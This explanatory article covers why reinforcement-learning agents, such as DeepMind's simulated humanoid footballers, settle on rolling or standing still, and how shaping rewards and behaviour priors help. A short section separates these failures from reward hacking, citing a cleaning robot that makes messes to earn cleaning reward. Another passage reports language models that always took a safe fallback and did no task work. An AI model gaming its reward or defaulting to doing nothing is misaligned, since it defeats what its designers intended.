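# How shaping rewards and behaviour priors keep reinforcement-learning agents out of degenerate local optima

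## Rewards, policies and local optima

Simulated humanoid footballers at the AI laboratory DeepMind rolled across the pitch instead of running when researchers put them into the full game without first training them in football skills (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021, *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*). The players learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. Rolling brought some reward because it got them to the ball, but they never learned to run, which would have brought more.

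Agents that learn to control a body often get stuck like this. Designers commonly respond by adding rewards that guide the agent step by step, or by pulling it towards movements it has already learned in simpler tasks. Why either might work depends on what the agent optimises and how it searches.

### How an agent learns from reward

At each step, an agent receives an observation (for a footballer, this might include its joint angles and the ball's position) and picks an action. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and it is now usually a neural network. Because the policy is probabilistic, the agent behaves a little differently each time and can find improvements by chance. Liu and colleagues' players acted every 30 milliseconds of simulated time, and each action set target positions for 56 joints. An episode is one complete attempt at the task,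 which for these players was a 45-second training match, or about 1,500 actions.

The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment until the end of the episode, often with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward one step later, and rₙ the last reward of the episode. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 all rewards count equally, and at γ = 0 only the current one counts. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a reward of 1 with γ at 0.99. The reward is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so agents have a mild incentive to hurry.

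Discounting shrinks a reward much more over longer waits. A footballer that acts every 30 milliseconds and will score in ten seconds is about 333 steps away from the goal. At γ = 0.99, that goal adds only about 0.035 to the player's return. Liu and colleagues gave each kind of reward its own discount factor, so that some could keep more of their value over long delays than others.

A policy-gradient method improves the policy directly. It runs the current policy, records which actions the agent took and what return followed, and shifts the network's parameters so that actions with high returns become more probable. The direction of the shift is the average, over the situations that the agent visits, of

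Q(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the parameters that would raise that probability fastest. Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a once and then going back to the current policy. That last clause matters a good deal for what follows.

Returns are noisy because a teammate can blunder just after a good kick. An actor-critic method therefore trains a second network, the critic, to predict returns, and raises the probability of an action if its return was higher than predicted. Liu and colleagues used a related method, Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation, which gives more weight to actions with a high predicted return and limits how much the policy can change in one update. In all of these methods, each new policy is a slightly altered copy of the last one.

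A sparse reward arrives only at the rare events that define the task. In the DeepMind game, a player received +1 when its team scored. A beginner that cannot stand up may play for a very long time without earning this reward. A shaping reward is an extra reward, usually given at every step, that is meant to guide learning towards the task. In the same game, the player closest to the ball on each team earned a reward for its speed towards the ball. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best, except for one mathematical family known as potential-based shaping.

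### Local and global optima

Here, a policy's score means its average return over many episodes. A global optimum is a policy that no other policy outscores. A local optimum is a policy that no small change improves, although a very different policy may score far higher.

*Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. There are two places, left and right, and two actions, "go left" and "go right". The agent tries to minimise cost. Crossing from one place to the other costs 2, staying on the left costs 1, and staying on the right costs nothing. The agent cannot tell where it is, so its policy is a single number, the probability of "go right". The discount factor is 0.8, and 60% of episodes start on the left.

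Always going right incurs an average penalty of 1.2, because the agent crosses once in 60% of episodes and incurs no penalty after that. Always going left incurs an average penalty of 5.4. Yet an agent that always goes left cannot improve in small steps. Suppose it is on the left and tries "go right" once. Crossing incurs a penalty of 2, and its usual policy then takes it straight back for another 2. The total discounted penalty is 6.8, compared with 5 for staying on the left.

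Going right helps an agent only if it keeps doing so. If the probability of "go right" is 0.01, two such actions in a row have a probability of 0.0001, so they barely affect the gradient. As the probability of going right rises from 0, the average cost climbs from 5.4 to a peak of about 6.7 near a probability of 0.32, then falls towards 1.2. A learner therefore reaches the good policy only if it starts beyond this peak, and otherwise ends at the bad one.

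Learning can also stop because small changes to the policy don't change the reward. *Policy Gradient with Tree Search* (Koren, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a ladder of five states with a single reward, for going right at the far end. An agent that starts at the near end and always goes left gets nothing, and changing any one action still gets it nothing, so the gradient is exactly zero. Sparse rewards tend to produce flat regions like this.

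Koren and colleagues also tried a ten-by-ten grid in which the agent started in one corner and a reward of 10 lay in the opposite corner. Two traps near the start each carried a penalty of 10. An agent trained by plain policy gradient with a small learning rate first learned to avoid the traps, and ended up staying in its starting corner.

Policy gradient does reach the global optimum if the set of policies is unrestricted and episodes start from a wide enough range of states. When Koren and colleagues let episodes on the ladder begin in any state, the plain method found the reward, though slowly. Neither condition is likely to hold for a neural network that moves a simulated body, since the network can represent only some policies and episodes begin in a tiny share of the possible states.

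Teams of agents can also get stuck in local optima. In an example from *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026), two cooperating agents each choose between actions a and b. Both do strictly better if both choose a, but near the point where both choose b, policy gradient makes them more likely to choose b.

Most trained policies probably sit at or near some local optimum, and nobody knows the best possible way for a 56-joint body to play football, so being at a local optimum is not much of a criticism in itself. A local optimum is degenerate when the behaviour is plainly poor, far below what the same agent could achieve on the same reward. This is partly a judgement, usually supported by a comparison. For example, Liu and colleagues' players with practised skills played much better against the same set of opponents than players without them, although both had the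 same body, rules and kinds of reward.

### The difference from reward hacking

An agent in a degenerate local optimum scores worse on the stated reward than it could. People often confuse this failure with reward hacking, perhaps because both produce odd-looking behaviour, but an agent that hacks its reward scores well on the stated reward by doing something the designer did not want. Murphy makes much the same distinction, between a reward function that is wrong and one that is right but hard to optimise.

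Researchers have long worried about wrong rewards. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a cleaning robot that makes messes to earn more reward for cleaning them up. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. In Murphy's football example, a player rewarded for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

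The same movement can be an example of either failure. Suppose a player's reward at each step is its speed towards the ball in metres per second. Rolling earns 1, running earns 3, and every half-learned attempt at running ends in a fall and earns less than 1. A player that keeps rolling is then in a degenerate local optimum, because running earns more and learning has failed to reach it.

If the player's legs are too weak to run faster than 0.5, rolling becomes the best policy available. If the designer wanted an upright gait, the reward is at fault because it has no term for posture, and the rolling is reward hacking. Changing the reward can also make rolling the best policy. If the player has strong legs again but the reward subtracts an effort penalty of 2.5 for running and 0.2 for rolling, running nets 0.5 and rolling nets 0.8, so a player that rolls is maximising the reward.

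Better exploration or a better starting point can get an agent out of a local optimum. If the reward is faulty, these measures only make the agent better at the wrong thing, so the designer has to change the reward or the rules instead.

The rules can cause degenerate behaviour even if the reward is sound. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents that game a training signal from agents that break the intended constraints of their environment. Handball was legal in DeepMind's simulated game, so the players that fell on the ball and hit it with their hands were not breaking its rules. Liu and colleagues class the technique as a poor local optimum.

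Shaping rewards make it somewhat harder to distinguish reward hacking from being stuck in a local optimum, because the agent then has two scores, one with the extra rewards and one without. Murphy's ball-toucher may do very well on the first and badly on the second. In that case it is hacking the shaped reward, and it is stuck only if some other policy scores higher on the total it was optimising.

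### Comparing policies and training runs

To pull a new policy towards an older one, a designer needs a measure of how far apart they are. The usual choice is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Suppose that a player near the ball can only kick or wait. The new policy p kicks with probability 0.9, and the older policy q kicks with probability 0.5. For each action, one takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, weights it by the new policy's probability, and adds up the results:

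D(p‖q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

The divergence is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. For continuous actions such as joint positions, an integral replaces the sum.

The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping p and q gives 0.511. It becomes large when the first distribution often does something that the second almost never does. For example, a policy that waits half the time has a divergence of 2.76 nats from one that waits once in a thousand. A penalty on the divergence of the new policy from the old one therefore falls most heavily on actions that the old policy would hardly ever take.

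Four more terms come up constantly in the experiments:

- A behaviour prior is a previously learned distribution over actions towards which training pulls a new policy.
- Distillation trains one network to reproduce the action probabilities of another, for instance by minimising the KL divergence between them.
- An ablation is an experiment that removes one component of a method to see what it contributed.
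- A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and so settles chance matters such as the network's initial weights.

Murphy warns that results in reinforcement learning can vary so much between runs that it is hard to draw valid conclusions from an experiment. Liu and colleagues trained each version of their method three times with different random seeds. Without the practised skills, players in two of the runs rolled, while those in the third learned to run but dived on the ball. Three runs are far too few to estimate how often such failures happen.

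## Why agents settle on rolling, diving or standing still

An untrained policy sends more or less random commands to the joints, so a simulated humanoid falls over almost at once and then twitches on the ground. Because it practically never scores, it learns nothing at first from the reward for goals.

An agent's first rewards come from whatever movements are easiest for an unskilled body. If it is rewarded for speed towards the ball, some twitches will earn a little reward, and an agent that is already lying down can make them without having to balance first. Training makes those movements more probable, so the next batch of experience contains more of them, performed slightly better, and training reinforces them again. The agent soon learns to roll passably well.

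Meanwhile the agent's behaviour becomes less random. Most of what it tries is now a variation on rolling, so it seldom gets to its feet, and is still about as clumsy as at the start when it does. Running would earn more, but only after a lot of practice, which the agent no longer gets. Diving on the ball probably develops in the same way at a later stage, when the agent can run but can't yet kick with control. Standing still is more likely where moving takes effort or risks a fall.

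Early luck can strongly affect which behaviour an agent settles on. Training methods often compare each return with a baseline, such as a critic's prediction. If the baseline is too low, every action looks better than expected, and training reinforces whatever the agent tries first. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) proves that, with such a baseline in a two-action problem, one common variant of policy gradient has a nonzero probability of choosing the worse action forever.

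### Crawling or walking

A small example with made-up numbers shows why an agent stops practising walking. Once a second, the agent either crawls or tries to walk. Crawling earns a reward of 0.3. Trying to walk earns 1.0 if the agent stays up and 0 if it falls, and at first it stays up in 5% of attempts.

Let w be the probability that the agent tries to walk, and p the probability that an attempt succeeds. The average reward per second is

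J = 0.3(1 − w) + pw = 0.3 + (p − 0.3)w

Trying to walk more often therefore helps only if p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is above 0.3. At 5%, an attempt earns 0.05 on average, compared with 0.3 for crawling.

Suppose the policy has one adjustable parameter, a preference for walking, and a standard S-shaped function converts it into the probability w. The policy gradient is then

w(1 − w)(p − 0.3)

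If the agent starts by trying each option half the time, this comes to −0.0625. Training keeps lowering the preference for walking until p reaches 0.3.

But p rises only with practice. Suppose it would rise steadily from 5% to 30% over 10,000 attempts, and that the agent updates its policy every 1,000 seconds, with each update halving the odds of walking. The agent tries to walk 500 times before the first update, then 333, 200 and 111 times before the next three. However long training lasts, the attempts total only about 1,260, and p levels off at around 8%.

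With enough practice, the agent might walk successfully 90% of the time and earn three times as much reward as it would by crawling. But the gradient depends on the return from walking at the agent's current skill, and does not include any improvement that an attempt might bring.

Plain policy gradient would lower the odds of walking more slowly than an update that halves them every time, because the factor w in the gradient shrinks as walking becomes rarer. In theory, the agent would keep trying to walk occasionally and eventually reach 30%, though this could take an extremely long time. In a real network, p could also fall, because crawling and walking share many weights and training on one can make the other worse.

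An agent that rarely tries walking is also slow to return to it, even if its skill improves. If p jumped to 60% when w was down to 0.01, the gradient would point towards walking but would be only 0.003. With the same skill and w at 0.5, it would be 0.075, or 25 times as large. An agent that can already walk 40% of the time when training starts avoids these problems, because the gradient points towards walking from the first update and every attempt adds practice.

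### Why complicated bodies make it worse

To walk, a real agent has to make a long sequence of choices that fit together, setting a target for every joint many times a second. If each of the 56 joints in DeepMind's simulated footballers independently had a 90% chance of being close enough to the right position, all of them would be close enough in only 0.3% of steps. This estimate is too pessimistic, because a body can tolerate errors in many of its joints, but it shows roughly how quickly the odds shrink as the number of joints grows.

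The choices also have to fit together over time. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) describes a chain of N steps on which an agent without directed exploration needs on the order of 2^N episodes to learn. The footballers took about 33 actions a second, so a chain lasting one second would require on the order of 2^33, or about 8.6 billion, episodes. Learning to walk must take far fewer because many different sequences count as walking, but chance alone is still a poor way to discover a gait.

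An agent may have to change how it moves several joints at once, and keep to the change, before its reward increases. DeWeese and Qu built a two-agent game with this structure. Each agent holds the number 0 or 1 and can see only its own number. They earn 3 per step if both choose 0 and 10 if both choose 1, but each loses 5 whenever it switches. Agents that have settled on 0 stay there. If one switches alone, it loses reward, and if both switch, they gain only by keeping to 1 for at least three steps. Policies for controlling a body usually vary each joint independently, so coordinating hips and knees is probably hard to learn for the same reason, although the game doesn't test this.

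A large number of possible actions can itself slow learning. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that on some problems, gradient ascent stays far from the best policy for a time that grows at least in proportion to the number of actions. Even with only three positions per joint, 56 joints allow about 5 × 10²⁶ combinations. The result doesn't apply directly to neural networks, because they don't learn about each combination separately.

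*Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) reports that a simulated humanoid was considerably harder to train than two other simulated bodies, largely because it had so many ways to move. The humanoid's gaits also differed a lot between random seeds under identical settings.

As Dharna and colleagues explain, designers of walking tasks commonly end the episode when the body drops below a set height, which saves time and makes training more stable. This also rules out rolling, but an agent that falls loses everything it could have earned in the rest of the episode. Suppose an episode lasts 20 seconds, standing still earns 0.1 per second and walking earns 1.0. An agent that stands still earns 2 in total, while one that tries to walk and falls after a second might earn 0.1. Standing still therefore earns more on average until nearly one in ten attempts to walk succeeds,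 and an agent that always stands still won't reach that success rate.

### How policy gradients stall

The simplest way for an agent to stall is never to reach a reward, as on Koren and colleagues' ladder. Occasionally trying every action may not get it moving again. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a chain of states that has a reward at the far end. In each state only one of four actions leads towards the reward, and the agent picks it less than a quarter of the time. On a chain of about 600 steps, or 18 seconds of play for DeepMind's footballers, the gradient is smaller than 10⁻⁷¹, so an agent that estimates it from experience would measure zero. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) proves more generally that any policy's gradient shrinks towards zero as its probability of earning a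 reward does.

An agent that does earn rewards can also stall. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, studied a learner with three actions that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. It starts by choosing them with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%, so its average reward is about 0.15. The gradient for each action is its probability multiplied by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. This gives 0.009 for the best action and 0.038 for the second-best, mainly because the learner tries the second-best action five times as often.

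The learner therefore quickly shifts towards the second-best action, and it needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. The worst action helps to keep it there, because each time the learner tries it, the average reward drops, which makes the second-best action look better than average and raises its probability further. Failed attempts at walking have the same effect in the crawling example, because every fall makes crawling look good by comparison.

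Mei and Osband's learner had exact gradients, so more accurate gradient estimates would not have helped it. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018) likewise found that noisy gradient estimates are not necessarily the main difficulty, and attributed the difficulty to the shape of the reward landscape.

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) examines how one network learns several things. The smallest case has two situations, each with its own correct action, and the network uses one shared parameter for both. Changing that parameter to help in one situation hurts in the other. If the agent gets ahead in one situation, its progress there can stall or reverse learning in the other until it has nearly mastered the first.

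By then it may hardly ever succeed in the second situation, which slows learning. If u is the agent's success rate in a situation, its learning speed there contains the factor u(1 − u), which is about 0.05 at a success rate of 5%. In supervised learning, where the correct answers are given, the factor is 1 − u, or 0.95 at the same success rate. In simulations that started from low performance, a fifth of the runs had a plateau where progress almost stopped. These plateaus disappeared when the experience came from a uniformly random policy or when each situation had its own network.

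Schaul and colleagues' agents eventually got past their plateaus. That may be of little practical use, because with eight situations each plateau took exponentially longer to overcome than the one before.

Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the most direct analysis of standing still in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*. Their agent picks one number per episode. Numbers further from zero take more effort, and the agent earns a reward for landing close to a target number. This can create two optima, one near the target and one near zero, where the agent saves effort but earns no reward. They call the optimum near zero "quitting".

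Whether quitting is a separate optimum depends partly on how widely the agent explores. There is only one optimum if the variance of the agent's exploration plus the variance of the bell-shaped reward around the target is more than 4/27 of the squared distance to the target. For a target at a distance of 1, this threshold is a combined standard deviation of about 0.38. Below it, quitting can become a separate optimum, so a trap can appear during training just because the agent's behaviour becomes less random.

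Starting far from the target slows learning even if effort carries no penalty. According to Vastola and colleagues' formula, an agent that starts six of these standard deviations from the target takes roughly 100,000 times as long to learn as one that starts three away. Their model is very simple, with one action per episode and no critic, and they expect a critic would ease some of these problems.

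An agent can also lose a good policy. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, trained agents to bid in repeated auctions. The most profitable bid is just above the rival's, and an agent that always bids below the rival wins nothing and earns zero. With one setting of an actor-critic method, all three runs improved substantially, then fell to almost zero profit and stayed there. A single update can push the agent's bids below the rival's, after which it rarely sees an outcome that would teach it to bid higher again. Near one collapse, the critic's errors were large enough to make bids just below the rival's look better than bids just above it. A runner that can barely keep its balance may be at similar risk.

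Language models can also settle for doing nothing. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes models that could earn a reward by completing a task or by carrying out a safe fallback. In the worst case, the trained model always chose the fallback and made no progress on the task. As with walking in the example above, the gradient shrank as other behaviour became less likely.

### When policy gradient does find the best policy

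Agarwal and colleagues' proof guarantees a global optimum only if the policy is unrestricted, with a separate parameter for every action in every state, and if any state can start an episode. The proof also requires exact gradients and small enough update steps.

A simulated footballer's network uses the same parameters in all situations, and this alone can stop it from learning the best behaviour. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) gives an example with shared parameters where the agent only chooses between actions, with no sequence of states. From some starting points, the best action never becomes even 5% as probable as one of the worse ones.

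The footballer also has to estimate its gradients from experience, and its matches rarely start with it already running at full speed. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether their result holds when the starting states don't cover every state. DeWeese and Qu note that the usual bounds on the remaining error become infinite if the starting states omit even one state that the best policy visits and the bound depends on.

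The proof also puts no limit on how long convergence takes. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs tasks on which the number of updates needed grows doubly exponentially in 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This happens even with exact gradients, a reasonable initial policy and good coverage of the starting states. These are worst cases, and agents may converge much faster on ordinary tasks. The theory shows that an agent can get stuck, but not how likely a particular footballer is to end up rolling.

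### Telling the causes apart

An agent that has rolled for a million episodes looks much the same whichever of three things has gone wrong.

An agent may settle on rolling, diving or standing still because it never meets the reward that would teach it to run. Its reward signal may also be misleading, so that better behaviour earns more but the first steps towards it earn less. In a task from *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018), a humanoid lying on its back earns more reward the higher it raises its body, up to a height of 1.1 metres. Sitting up earns reward immediately, and the agent has to give up that reward to find out how to stand. *Keeping Your Distance* (2019) describes the same problem with rewards for getting closer to a goal, which leave the best outcome unchanged but can create places where agents get stuck.

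Rolling may be a real optimum of the reward the designer wrote. In Vastola and colleagues' model, doing nothing is the best policy if the reward at the target is too small to justify the effort.

A plateau in the learning curve doesn't show whether an agent has learned the intended behaviour or is stuck in a poor local optimum. In *Deriving Rewards for Reinforcement Learning from Symbolic Behaviour Descriptions of Bipedal Walking* (2023), simulated two-legged walkers levelled off with both sparse and shaped rewards, but the one with the sparse reward did so at much shorter distances.

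A better test is to take a policy that already moves well, such as a hand-built controller or one that copies recorded human movement, and score it on the same reward without training it. If it scores no higher than rolling, the designer should suspect the reward. If it scores higher, the agent is stuck in a local optimum, and the next step is to compare the returns from its ordinary episodes with those from episodes in which it happened to try something closer to the good behaviour.

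| Cause | Score of the good policy | Return when the agent tries something closer to it |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | Higher than the agent's | About the same as usual |
| Misleading signal | Higher than the agent's | Lower than usual |
| Real optimum | No higher than the agent's | No higher than usual |

The good policy should have as much random variation in its actions as the agent has in training. An agent whose gait works perfectly without that variation may fall over with it, in which case crawling might really be the better choice during training.

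If no good policy is available for comparison, training with different random seeds is a weaker test. When one run earns much more reward than the rest, the others were stuck, but runs that all do equally badly may have reached the same local optimum. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, some of the humanoid's gaits earned less reward than others, which suggests that they were local optima. Other gaits looked different but earned about the same.

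An agent can also find a good behaviour and fail to learn it. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, notes that deep reinforcement-learning agents have to compress the experience they collect into a neural network. A designer can check for this failure by comparing the agent's best recorded episodes with its typical ones, although some of the best will have been lucky.

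## How dense shaping rewards guide learning, and how they mislead it

If an agent never earns its reward, the designer can reward partial progress. Suppose an untrained footballer lies 10 metres from the ball. One twitch moves it 1 centimetre closer and another moves it 2. A reward for goals gives zero for both. A shaping reward of 1 for every metre gained gives 0.01 for the first twitch and 0.02 for the second, so training can favour the second twitch long before the player scores.

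The shaping reward also arrives sooner. When a player scores, any of the hundreds of actions before the goal may have helped, and the agent may need many goals to learn which ones did. A reward for approaching the ball comes in the same step as the movement it rewards.

Shaping rewards can mislead an agent if it gets more reward by collecting them than by doing the task. Whether it does depends largely on what happens to the shaping reward when the agent undoes its own progress.

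### Rewards for going in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward for riding towards the goal and received no penalty for riding away from it. According to a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Each circle earned a net reward because the agent lost nothing on the half that took it away from the goal.

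The goal was 1,000 metres away. About 20 years later, agents with more advanced learning algorithms reached it without any shaping, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024). The amount of shaping a task needs therefore depends partly on the learning algorithm.

A football-playing agent could exploit the same flaw. Suppose it starts 10 metres from the ball, earns 1 for every metre it moves closer to it, and loses nothing when it retreats. It could repeatedly run 2 metres forward and 2 metres back, earning 2 each time. If each loop takes two seconds, the agent can complete 22 loops in a 45-second match and earn 44, compared with 10 for running straight to the ball and 1 for scoring a goal.

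Now suppose the player also loses 1 for every metre it retreats. The loop earns 2 − 2 = 0, and so does any other path that ends where it started. The total depends only on how far from the ball the player starts and finishes.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), known as its potential, which should be higher in more promising states. An agent that moves from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

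F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. If the potential is minus the distance to the ball and γ is 1, F is simply the distance gained in that step, and it is negative when the player retreats. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to the reward leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses.

To see why, add up the discounted shaping rewards over an episode:

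[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens with every later state except the last. After T steps, the sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent doesn't control where an episode starts, so shaping changes every policy's score by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

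Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, credit a 2017 paper by Marek Grześ with the condition that the final state must have zero potential. They note that it also applies when a time limit ends the episode, which designers can easily overlook. Suppose a footballer starts 10 metres from the ball, its potential is minus its distance from the ball, and γ is 1. A player that scores once and finishes the match 8 metres from the ball earns 1 for the goal and 2 from shaping, a total of 3. A player that never scores but finishes right next to the ball earns 10, so shaping gives the worse player the higher total reward. If the designer sets the potential to zero when the match ends, wherever the player is, both players earn 10 from shaping, and the scorer's total is 11 to the other player's 10.

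Ng and colleagues also showed that any shaping reward without this form will change the best policy in some task, so only this form is safe for a designer who knows nothing about the task's rewards and dynamics.

### What the guarantee doesn't cover

Potential-based shaping preserves bad local optima as well as good policies, because it shifts every policy's score equally. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, note that the policy gradient stays the same too. In the earlier example of an agent that either crawls or tries to walk, if the potential is higher for an upright body, the agent gains reward for getting up but loses it when it falls, so a failed attempt to walk still earns nothing overall.

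Potential-based shaping can still speed up learning, because real agents don't have exact gradients. An actor-critic agent often estimates an action's value from the next few rewards plus the critic's prediction for the state that follows. Early in training, the critic hasn't learned that getting up usually ends in a fall, so getting up looks like progress and the agent gets some practice at it. This advantage probably fades as the critic improves.

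Q-learning keeps a table of Q-values, which estimate the return from each action in each state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that, given the same experience, a Q-learning agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent that starts with the potentials added to its Q-values. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about how good each state is.

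Wiewiora points out that if an agent's initial estimates are too low, the time it needs to find a goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In a deterministic environment, optimistic estimates reduce this to polynomial growth.

A shaping reward without the guarantee can remove one local optimum and create another. In the crawling example, crawling earns 0.3 and a successful attempt to walk earns 1.0. Suppose the designer adds 0.6 for each second that the agent is upright, and a failed attempt keeps it upright for half a second. At the initial success rate of 5%, an attempt now earns about 0.37 on average, so the agent has a reason to stop crawling. But standing still earns 0.6, and walking becomes the better choice only when about 23% of attempts succeed, not much lower than the original 30%. The agent may well end up standing still instead of crawling.

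### Walls, discounting and first guesses

Distance is a poor measure of progress when the agent has to move away from the goal to reach it. Suppose the ball is 5 metres in front of a player, behind a wall that extends 3 metres to either side. Walking sideways to the end of the wall increases the distance to 5.83 metres, so the player loses 0.83 in reward before it gains any. The full route to the ball still earns the highest total reward, 5, but the first metre sideways loses about 0.1, so an agent that explores in small steps may stay behind the wall. Trott and colleagues described this kind of trap in *Keeping Your Distance*.

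Discounting can make the shaping reward negative even for a step in the right direction. Suppose the potential rises evenly from 0 at 50 metres from the ball to 1 at the ball, and γ is 0.99. A player that stands still at 25 metres has a potential of 0.5, so it earns 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.005 per step. To break even, it has to raise its potential by about 0.00505 in a single step, which means moving 25 centimetres closer to the ball. At the DeepMind footballers' 30 milliseconds per step, it would have to run at 8.4 metres per second. A slower player receives a negative reward for approaching the ball, although its reward for standing still would be slightly lower.

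Making the potential negative, so that it rises from −1 to 0, reverses the problem. The player then earns 0.005 per step for standing still, and also earns a reward for backing away at less than 8.4 metres per second. Müller and Kudenko showed that every continuous potential has a flaw like this. They used potentials that grow exponentially towards the goal, so the progress needed to earn a positive reward is the same everywhere. With their settings, the player in this example would still have to run at about 4.8 metres per second.

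The guarantee still holds because the rewards add up correctly over the whole episode. But an agent that has just started learning compares each reward with its initial estimates, which may be wrong.

Müller and Kudenko tested this on a 25-by-25 grid with a perfect potential, the return that the best policy would earn from each square. With this potential, the best action in any square earns a shaped reward of exactly zero, and every other action earns less. When all Q-values started at 1, every action did worse than its Q-value predicted, so the agent had to try them all, possibly several times. When they started at −1, the first action the agent tried could look better than the untried ones, so the agent tended to repeat it. Neither agent found the best route within 100,000 steps. An agent whose Q-values started at zero learned quickly but took much longer to become reliable, and starting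 the Q-values within 0.01 of zero fixed that.

Neural networks make it hard to choose initial estimates, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-final state adds b to the reward for every step that doesn't end the episode. The best value is

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

where Q₀ is the initial estimate and r is the ordinary reward per step. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley and loses 1 per step until it does. Initial estimates are close to zero, so b should be about 1. Of the values that Müller and Kudenko tried, only 0 and 1 let the agent solve the task reliably, and 1 worked best.

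The shift has a drawback because the final state must keep a potential of zero. On a grid with a reward of −1 per step, a discount factor of 0.95 and initial estimates of zero, b is 1, so every other state's potential drops by 20. Ending an episode then appears to earn an extra 20, even if the agent ran out of time. In some of Müller and Kudenko's runs, the agent kept returning to squares where the time limit had once stopped it and never learned to reach the goal.

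Making the potential larger doesn't solve the problem either. If a state next to the goal has a potential of 10 and reaching the goal earns 1, the final step earns 1 − 10 = −9. The agent has already received the 10, so the total is correct, but an agent early in training sees a large penalty for finishing the task.

### Teaching a humanoid to run

Jeon and colleagues tested potential-based shaping on a simulation of the MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot. They fixed its arms in place and trained it to run and turn at commanded speeds using its ten leg joints. The basic reward was for matching the commands, with penalties for jerky movement, high torques and falling. They then added three shaping terms, one each for an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres, and straight, symmetrical legs.

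Jeon and colleagues compared the basic reward alone, the basic reward with these terms added directly at every step, and the basic reward with the same terms used as potentials. They did ten training runs with each version and scored every run on the basic reward.

| | Basic reward only | Direct shaping | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the basic reward | Middle | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
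| Variance between runs | 2.025 | 1.905 | 0.946 |
| Typical flaw | Legs turned inward | Follows the shaping terms too closely | None reported |

Potential-based shaping made learning only marginally faster. Its larger benefit was to cut the variance between runs by about half. Earlier studies had found large speed-ups, but mostly on grids and other simple systems.

Runners trained on the basic reward alone turned their legs inward. Jeon and colleagues think this made them more stable from side to side and helped them avoid falling early in training. The habit persisted, and these runners often fell when they turned at high speed. Both forms of shaping corrected the inward-turned gait, which was probably a mild local optimum, since runners with potential-based shaping scored slightly higher on the same basic reward.

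Direct shaping had a stronger influence on posture. Robots trained with it had an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the designers' target, compared with 0.639 metres for those trained with potential-based shaping. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its usual value, large direct rewards made the robot run worse. The reward for an upright torso worsened its running most, because a runner's torso naturally sways and leans into turns. Varying the weights had much less effect with potential-based shaping.

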